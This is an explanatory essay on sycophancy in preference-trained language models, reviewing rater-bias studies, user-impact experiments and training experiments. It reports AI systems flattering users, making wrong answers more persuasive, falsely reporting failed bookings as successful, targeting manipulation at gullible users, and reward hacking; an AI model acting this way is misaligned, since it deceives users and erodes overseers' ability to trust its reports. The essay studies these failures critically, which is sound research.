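The percentages in the muscle example are illustrations, not estimates of how any commercial assistant behaves, because the effect depends on k times the reward gap and developers seldom publish either. Actual training also stops well short of the exact optimum and uses a reward model trained on a finite number of comparisons.

The theorems treat each prompt separately, as though the developer could freely set the probabilities of its answers. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding agreement with users about films may also make the assistant more likely to agree with them about medicine. Rewarding accuracy in arithmetic may likewise improve accuracy in other subjects. The formulas don't cover these effects, and only training experiments can show how far they extend.

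Endorsing a false belief is also only one of several possible failures. An answer can be right but overconfident, and the sycophancy theorems do not cover stated confidence. Statisticians can score stated probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score.

The exponential formula can fail for agents. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a minimal counterexample in which an agent has only one available action, and a fair coin then decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. Applying the exponential weights to whole sequences of events at k = 1 gives a 73% chance of success, but the true chance stays at 50% because training cannot affect the coin. The formula is exact for text, where the model chooses every word. When the result depends on a web server or another person's reply, the correct calculation reweights only the agent's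 choices and leaves the world's probabilities unchanged.

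## Studies of raters and users

If people's choices are biased, we can use the formulas to predict how the trained assistant will behave, but we have to observe people to learn whether they are biased and in which direction. Users have more reason than raters to welcome an answer that takes their side, because they ask about their own health, work and quarrels. Raters mostly judge other people's conversations and lose nothing if the answer is wrong.

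### Agreement with the user's beliefs

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants and found that most gave way easily to users. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user objected to its answer, and a user who hinted at a wrong answer could lower LLaMA 2's accuracy by up to 27%. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers then asked whether that feedback rewarded agreement.

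They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' choices between two answers. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user believed. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

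Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward written as a weighted list of traits that a person can read. The fitted model predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The raters also favoured truthful answers. Their preference for agreement was small, but intensive training can greatly amplify a preference of that size. The estimates depend on labels from GPT-4, which could have marked a plausible falsehood as truthful.

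In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues directly compared truthful answers with answers that agreed with a user's misconception. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

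The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction, which gave no reasons, 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored above the agreeing answer, and the results were close to even only on the hardest misconceptions, where the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

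These raters had no internet access, which probably made them worse judges. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so nobody was telling them that they were wrong, and they probably judged better than people who did hold those beliefs would have.

Choosing answers with this reward model still made them more truthful, but by less than half as much as was possible. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and let different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer picked by the Claude 2 reward model was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth lowered this to about 25%, and could go no lower because the model had written no truthful answers to the remaining misconceptions.

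Raters can also misjudge accuracy because of tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, then compared the factual errors that crowd workers reported with those the researchers found. The crowd workers tended to miss errors, especially in the assertive answers. This problem is more basic than a preference for confident answers, and asking raters about accuracy separately from preference does not fix it, because tone distorts the accuracy ratings too.

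More recent work has narrowed the claim about agreement. Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) makes this distinction with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid, and applies it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement varied with the subject, the instructions to raters and how open the user seemed to correction. On this evidence, human preference data favours flattery in some areas, and a developer who penalised all validation would also remove a good deal of deserved agreement.

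*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the demonstrations that models imitate in supervised fine-tuning. It finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measures how far each training example points along it. Both kinds of data pointed towards sycophancy, and of the models compared, only OLMo 3 had preference data that was more sycophantic than its demonstrations. Models therefore learn some sycophancy before preference training begins. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. Preference training could still amplify sycophancy, because amplification depends on the difference between the winning and losing answers to the same prompt, and this difference can vary a lot between datasets with the same average level of sycophancy.

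### Length, formatting and phrasing

Length, which is easier to measure than beliefs, was already a known weakness of reward models when Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries, and its effect was large in later assistants. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) review this work in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They note that longer answers win comparisons, that training therefore makes answers longer, and that length accounts for much of the measured gain from preference optimisation. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

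*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five such cues: length, the number of paragraphs, the overlap in wording between two texts, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold type. None of them makes an answer right or wrong, but some may make it easier to read, so raters aren't simply mistaken to like them. A reward model goes wrong when it learns the cue instead of the clarity that the cue often accompanies.

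*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that biases persist even in strong reward models. It examines five open models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time and three others close to the best available. The tests use benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, such as school mathematics problems, where the right answer is known and the effect of a bias on accuracy can be measured. The paper tries to correct the simpler biases by finding the signal inside the network that a simple classifier could use to detect the unwanted feature, then removing that signal. This suits a bias with a clear marker, such as length, but it is less obvious how to find a single signal for agreeing with the user when the user is wrong.

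Zamaraeva and colleagues illustrate a limit of pairwise comparison that applies even to careful raters. They found that papers on language processing used the phrase "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Papers that GPT models wrote from the titles and abstracts of real papers used it even more often. Two experienced reviewers, who didn't know where each example came from, found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about one in ten of those from 2026. About half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that would annoy a given reviewer.

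The researchers then looked for the cause in open preference datasets and reward models. Raters favoured answers with the construction, and reward models preferred a sentence that contained it to the same sentence without it. Models also used it more when instructed to be honest. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a single disavowal reads as careful and candid, so it gives an answer a slight advantage in each comparison. Readers' irritation builds up over many pages, so raters comparing two short answers don't see it. The same reasoning could apply to reassurance. A kind sentence improves a single answer, which is all a rater would judge, but a year of them might mislead the person reading them.

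### How stable raters' judgements are

A comparison is useful evidence about an answer only if the rater would make the same choice again and others would mostly agree. Agreement is modest, at about 73% among the InstructGPT raters. In HH-RLHF, where crowd workers received less guidance, they agreed with researchers on 63% of pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked a new group of people to judge pairs from that dataset, and they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

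Raters can be fairly accurate even when they agree only 63% of the time. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that each rater independently identifies it with the same probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then corresponds to raters who are right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time. Developers can therefore correct for this kind of disagreement by paying more raters to judge each pair.

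The calculation fails when raters make the same mistake. If all five miss a wrong drug dosage because the prose is confident, the agreement rate is perfect despite the error. According to earlier work that Wu cites, more than 30% of examples in preference data show differences of opinion that have systematic causes and are not just noise.

Wu's main experiment tested whether raters know what they have chosen. It used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and asks them to explain it. Fifty people recruited online picked the better of two AI answers and then justified the choice on a new page. For four of each person's choices, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their selection. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

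One participant correctly preferred an answer that explained the title "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

This result is striking, but it supports only limited conclusions. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation, and in the experiment the swap came after the person had chosen, so the original choice could have been sensible. The justification page also didn't show the two answers side by side, and some participants gave reasons that fitted the answer they had actually picked. The experiment does undermine written justifications as a check on quality, because raters asked to explain a choice may fluently and sincerely defend almost any answer they are shown. It also suggests that many of these preferences were weak to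 begin with.

Labelling errors do the most damage on pairs where the preference is weak. Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the gap between the models' scores for good and bad answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed, and halved at 16% for one model and 33% for the other. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. When half the labels were reversed, so that they contained no information, the models still didn't give random scores but relied more heavily on length.

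Wu also used these damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then graded the selected answers with an undamaged model. At 50% reversal, the selected answers were no better than random picks, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising and would have looked like steady progress to a developer who watched only them.

Better conditions help raters when the problem is a lack of effort or knowledge. Instructions and checks helped Stiennon and colleagues' raters, and Hosking and colleagues, reading carefully themselves, caught errors that crowd workers had missed. The misconception study suggests that further help would be most useful on hard questions that raters have no way to look up, since its raters did worst on those. Expertise helps less with matters of taste. The two reviewers in the "rather than" study had years of experience and found similar numbers of uses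 annoying, but they seldom agreed on which ones.

Replacing people with language models exchanges these weaknesses for others. Wu gave 15 models the same treatment, calmly telling each that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when the experimenter correctly named the model's choice and pressed it to change its mind, the median model did so in 91% of cases. Some of the apparent self-knowledge also depended on the model seeing its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice 1.5% of the time when that reasoning was still in view, and 52% when its first reply had contained only the letter of its choice. An AI grader that scores each answer once, without any discussion, doesn't face this pressure directly, but an answer containing arguments aimed at the grader might exploit the same weakness.

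### How often assistants take the user's side

Raters judge responses to other people's problems. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how an assistant's agreement affects the person who has the problem. They first measured how often assistants approve of what users have done, then ran three experiments on 2,405 people.

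The measurement covered 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from an advice columnist or a highly rated answer from Reddit. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

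Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each response. The main measure, the endorsement rate, is the share of responses that explicitly approve of the user's action, out of all those that explicitly approve or disapprove. For the forum posts, where the models had to give a one-word verdict, it is the share of verdicts in the user's favour.

The headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". A table in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), shows that this means percentage points. On the advice requests, humans endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, while the models averaged 87%, with a range of 77% to 94%. The difference is 48 percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users' actions about 120% more often than humans did.

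| Prompts | Human rate | Average model rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| Forum posts judged in the wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% | 51 points |
| Harmful or dubious acts | none reported | 47% | 47 points, if humans count as zero |

The figure of 49 matches the average of the three differences, although Cheng and colleagues do not state the formula. It can't be an ordinary percentage increase, because that can't be calculated from a baseline of zero.

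The advice figures also don't show how many answers took no side. GPT-4o classified 57% to 86% of the models' answers this way, and 68% of the human ones. Across all answers, people explicitly approved in 12% of cases and explicitly disapproved in 19%. The models approved in 11% to 40% and disapproved in only 2% to 7%. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved no more often than people did, so the most consistent difference between assistants and human advisers was that assistants rarely told people they had done something wrong.

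Every post in the forum set had a guilty verdict, so a model that chose at random would have sided with the user half of the time, about as often as the average model did (51%). The result shows that these models often disagreed with the community, but separating favouritism from poor judgement would require a set with equal numbers of innocent and guilty users. The community can also be wrong, though Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used crowd workers' verdicts as the baseline.

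The measurements date from March to August 2025, and the version of GPT-4o tested came before the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact rates describe that earlier generation.

### What agreement does to the user

In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In one conflict, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife miscarried. Participants read an AI answer telling them either that they had done nothing wrong or that they had. They then wrote to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the damage by apologising, taking some step to improve matters or changing their behaviour.

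In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel of their own, for example over a sibling left off a party list, and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the model to regard the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, and another to regard it as unreasonable and wrong. The agreeable version was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed the users at close to the same rate when given the same conversations without special instructions.

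| Difference between agreeing and disagreeing answers | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (points out of 7) | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair (points out of 7) | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect, since they had much more information about the quarrel than the model did. Still, a full point on a seven-point scale is a lot after one short chat. In the letters participants wrote, 75% of those who had read the disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one. The letters are the study's closest measure of behaviour, but the analysis was exploratory and nobody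 sent them.

A verdict had the same effect on people's judgement whether its tone was warm or machine-like. Participants trusted an answer more and rated it higher when told that a human had written it, but it shifted their judgement of the conflict no more than an answer labelled as AI. People can evidently trust a source less and still be swayed by its verdict, so a disclaimer that the advice comes from a machine would be weak protection.

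Agreeable answers may make users less willing to apologise partly because they leave out the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the approving model mentioned that point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving one. A user who goes eight turns without considering why her sister was hurt has little reason to ring her. This analysis was also exploratory, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether mentioning the other side would be enough to restore users' willingness to apologise.

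People liked the answers that had this effect on them, and rated the quality of approving answers 9% to 15% higher. In the tone experiment and the live chats, they also trusted the model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Participants described the agreeing model as objective or unbiased about as often as the disagreeing one (7% and 8% of written comments), so few seem to have noticed that it had taken their side from the start. In the experiment that varied the source, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

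Developers who train on user satisfaction have reason to worry, because users give higher ratings to answers that move their judgement of a quarrel away from that of outsiders. A rater with no stake in the quarrel might have caught the problem, but the rating comes from the user, whom the answer has just persuaded.

Several features of the design limit how far the result applies. Nobody received a neutral answer, because people in trials often read neutral answers as approval. The study therefore compares full approval with full disapproval, and we can't tell how much of the gap in the live chats comes from the model flattering some users and how much from it disparaging others. Each participant also saw only one version, so "preferred" means that one group gave higher ratings than another, not that people chose flattery when shown both answers. All participants lived in the United States.

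The outcomes are also mostly stated intentions, recorded minutes after a single session. The experiments did not track whether people apologised a week later, whether the friendship recovered or whether they went back to the model. The word "dependence" in the paper's title is based on what people said about their future use of the model. One-off experiments can't show whether repeated use would deepen the effect or whether people would tire of a model that always agrees.

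### Blunt answers and accurate answers

The live chats don't show that an assistant should simply disagree more, because the disapproving model judged users no better than the approving one. It was instructed to treat the user as wrong before the user had typed anything. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a case, so some users had presumably behaved well, and the model was wrong to tell them otherwise. A community had at least judged the imagined conflicts. Without such a judgment in the live chats, a fall in a user's belief that they were right might have been a correction or a new mistake.

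Neither a pleasant tone nor a severe one is a good guide to accuracy. An assistant that learns to sound severe because raters reward severity has only learned to imitate another style. The misconception study also suggests that when people prefer a pleasant answer, it is often the better one. A bare "no, that's wrong" nearly always lost to the persuasive falsehood, while a correction that included an explanation usually won. The explained correction is also more useful to a person who wants to understand the mistake.

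Preferences therefore carry information about quality. Truthfulness raised an answer's chances of being preferred in Sharma and colleagues' regression, and selecting answers with a real reward model reduced false agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that the largest margins in favour of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferences stop being informative on hard questions, on confident errors and in disputes that involve the rater. Someone who leaves a chat feeling vindicated about a quarrel with her sister may rate it quite differently once her sister has stopped calling, so some researchers now collect feedback only after people know how things turned out.

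## Training experiments with preference objectives

Raters slightly prefer agreement and confident prose, and strong optimisation can magnify this preference. To measure the effect, researchers train a model to win approval and compare it with the version they started from. The results depend heavily on whose approval is used, because a rater who checks an answer against a text rewards different things from a user who wants encouragement. Researchers can also train a model to write in a more likeable style without collecting any judgements.

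### Raters' choices and five tests of trustworthiness

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and a Llama model (7 billion) on about 100,000 of the crowd workers' comparisons in HH-RLHF. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with a reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. They tested the models after every stage, so we can see which stage produced each change.

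| Test | What the model had to do | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue a sentence that tends to elicit abuse | No clear change | Imitation raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agreed with a prejudiced statement | Agreement up 150% | Imitation |
| Ethics | Say whether a wrongful act was wrong | Missed wrongs down 31% | Imitation, then PPO and DPO |
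| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to a TruthfulQA question | Accuracy down 25% | Imitation |
| Privacy | Withhold details marked as private | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

The ethics figure is relative to the starting level, and the others appear to be too. The models failed to recognise 56.8% of the wrongful acts before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

The models therefore got worse on three tests and better on one, but the improvement is doubtful. In the ethics test, the researchers described 983 acts, such as looking at another student's exam, and asked whether each was morally wrong. Every act was wrong, so the right answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, they asked whether the model agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements, so yes was always the biased answer. A model that had merely learned to say yes more often would therefore improve on ethics and get worse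 on stereotypes, as these models did. Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy in the stereotype result but treat the ethics result as a real gain. Including some harmless acts in the ethics test would have shown whether the models had improved at judging right and wrong or were just saying yes more often.

Most of the damage to truthfulness occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before the models learned from comparisons. At this stage, a model copies the preferred answers and never sees the rejected ones. An earlier language model had written both, so even the preferred answers could be poor. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that copies the preferred answers therefore learns some toxic language, while one that learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers moves away from it.

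Leaks of private details came mainly from models trained with PPO and DPO. In this test, the developer's instructions say that phone numbers are private, the user's message lists several people's numbers, and the user then asks for one of them. Answering reveals nothing new, because the user supplied the number. But the model still follows the user's latest request over an instruction that forbids it, which is a small case of exceeding its authority.

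InstructGPT, by contrast, mostly became more truthful. OpenAI had supervised its raters more closely, and people had written the model's demonstrations. The models and test format also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the raters. Still, this result shows that preference training doesn't always make models less truthful. Li and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters.

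They also estimated how much each training example had contributed to each change, using an approximation of how a model's errors would shift if that example were given more weight. A developer could use these scores to find and delete the most harmful comparisons. The researchers did not retrain a model without those comparisons, so we don't know how much deleting them would help.

### Wrong answers that become harder to catch

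Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human evaluators could still spot trained models' mistakes, which none of the tests above measured. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025 and became one of the best-known pieces of evidence against training models for human approval.

It covers two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of such arguments. The other was more general and had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

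In the programming task, another model wrote Python solutions to competition problems. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human data to train a reward model, so they imitated human checking. Because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests for its problem. For the final results, a program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

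Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per question and could see the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
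|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

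The trained reading model's wrong answers were more convincing. Both versions made up evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model kept to its choice and supported it with plausible quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators found the code hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which it tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator easily caught its mistake.

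Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness itself, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Evaluators judged 160 of the original questions again. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before. The reward no longer depended on how well the reading model explained its answers, and its weak arguments often left evaluators unsure. In programming, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the code worked. Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing therefore depends on the reward.

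### The failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this experiment. When the researchers reran the reading task with the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. These results led them to examine the model's input closely.

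The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text contained enough information to answer the question, it judged that it didn't for 86 to 88% of examples. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. For most questions, then, neither the model being trained nor the reward model had any way to tell which option was right. Training still made the arguments sound better. The invented quotations are also less surprising given that the model had no access to the passage it was supposed to quote.

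Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up for the general reward model by giving the full story to both the model and the judge. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 to handle the longer texts, had the model reason before it answered, and made some smaller changes. The predicted reward and accuracy now rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original, accuracy had slipped from about 52% to about 50%.

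Chandna and colleagues blame the original reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but their control experiment doesn't support this. By reward hacking they mean that accuracy falls as the reward rises. In the control, they cut the stories again and hid them from the judge, while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but something else, perhaps the older model or the format of its answers, must have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

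That fall was only about two points, and the main claim from Wen and colleagues was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. A result in which reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, as in the control experiment, fits that description quite well.

The replication covered only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has measured how often people accept wrong answers from a model trained with the corrected set-up. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although its judge had not been given the story either. For programming, they inspected the data without repeating the training, and found that the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They stopped there partly because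 of the computing required, since each run on full stories occupied eight large graphics processors for about three days.

The original team replied that they withheld the story from the judge deliberately, because people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, and because judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. They added that truncation is common because many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They still described the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepted that others might define "unintended" differently. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier study had other aids for checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned these choices.

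The reply is reasonable about the judge, because raters often assess answers without reading the source. It is much weaker about the model, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document is unlikely to hide most of it from the model. The study's evaluators also had the passage, so a reward model without it was a poor substitute for them.

People accepted far more wrong answers after training than before. The dispute over the code does not change that finding, but the explanation for it needs correcting. The reading models learned from a judge that could not check anything, which accidentally reproduced the rater with a partial view in Lang and colleagues' model. The experiment is decent evidence that training against such a judge makes falsehoods more persuasive, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF does so when the model and the judge both have the text. In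 the only corrected run so far, training made the model considerably more accurate.

The programming result is more reliable, since the model received most of the problems in full. But the reward was based on two easy tests, chosen to resemble what hurried people check, and no rater took part in the training. The lesson is therefore mainly about weak checks, including automatic ones. The run with a correctness reward is also more informative about programming than about reading. If its reading half used the same truncated stories, the gain in reading must have come from the few questions the model could still answer, or from clues in the wording of the answer options.

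### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval can teach a model to mislead people. They distinguish user feedback from the judgements of paid raters, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had already studied user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by a second language model. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad marks rather than from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it suits the kind of feedback that a product collects. They retrained the model on the new marks after each round of conversations until satisfaction stopped rising.

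They set up four kinds of conversation in which a dishonest or harmful answer could earn better marks:

- Users describe a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and like to hear encouragement.
- Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and they can't see the error.
- Users are unsure whether to try something harmful and give better marks later in the conversation if they go ahead and enjoy it.
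- Users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the risks when users were undecided. In the booking conversations, it learned to report success when the booking tool had returned an error. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. In unattended use, false reports of success are the kind of fault that matters most, because a traveller who trusts one may not discover that the booking failed until they reach the airport.

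Not every user likes harmful encouragement, such as being told that another drink would be fine, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first set-up with simulated users who mostly didn't reward it. The background descriptions of those who did hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else proper advice.

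We would expect this from the exact solution of the training objective, because good feedback from 98 users doesn't protect the other two if the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. Such targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. Suppose the model gives harmful encouragement to all of the susceptible 2% and to nobody else. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful case, and the average answer quality will look excellent.

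Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did little to reveal the harmful behaviour, as the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, which improved the safety scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. A developer who looked only at the scores would have overestimated the improvement. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

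The researchers also let the trained models reason privately before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy. More often, the models argued that the rewarded behaviour was good for the user. Relying on a model's written reasoning to catch manipulation is therefore risky, since sincere-sounding arguments can accompany a harmful answer.

These experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and they admit that the conversations with undecided users are unrealistic. The hints that a user was gullible were also fairly plain, because the researchers had a model write them into the user's description. Real conversations may give weaker clues, but many more of them over months of use. The booking conversations depend least on unusual users, since anyone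 who can't see an error is likely to be happier with "your flight is booked" than with an apology.

### Claims that please a shopper

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a milder setting, in which a shopper asks an assistant about three products. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The assistants were small Llama models trained in the *RLHS* project to satisfy shoppers at the end of a conversation. The papers call this training RLHF, but the feedback came from a larger model, not from people. That model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the shopper and chose between the service of two assistants.

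In the test, Liang and colleagues varied what the assistant was told about a feature the shopper wanted, such as 8K resolution on a television. The cheapest product had the feature in a third of cases, lacked it in another third, and came with no information about it in the rest. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. The table shows the share of cases in which Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) claimed the feature was present.

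| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of the assistant's positive claims that were supported by its own information fell from about 73% before training to about 39% after. When it had no information, the assistant expressed uncertainty 62% of the time before training and 10% after.

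The effect is very strong compared with the muscle example. Training multiplied the odds of an unsupported yes by about 21 when the assistant had no information and by about 16 when it had been told that the feature was missing. If every such claim had the same advantage in reward, optimisation pressure times that advantage would have to be about 3 to produce increases of this size. This is unsurprising, because the shoppers couldn't see a product's features and so had no reason to rate a pleasant falsehood about them lower. More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

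The assistant might have lost track of the facts, or it might have kept track of them and stopped reporting them. Liang and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and reading off the probability it gave to "true". They then calculated the correlation r between these probabilities and the assistant's claims, and defined a "Bullshit Index":

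$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

The index is 0 when claims follow the model's own probabilities perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It takes the absolute value because a consistent liar's claims, which are always the opposite of what the probabilities suggest, still depend on those probabilities. After training, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model was uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it was confused about it. This is plausible, but the index would also rise for any assistant that said yes to almost everything, and the probability of one word in a quiz is only a rough measure of what a model has stored.

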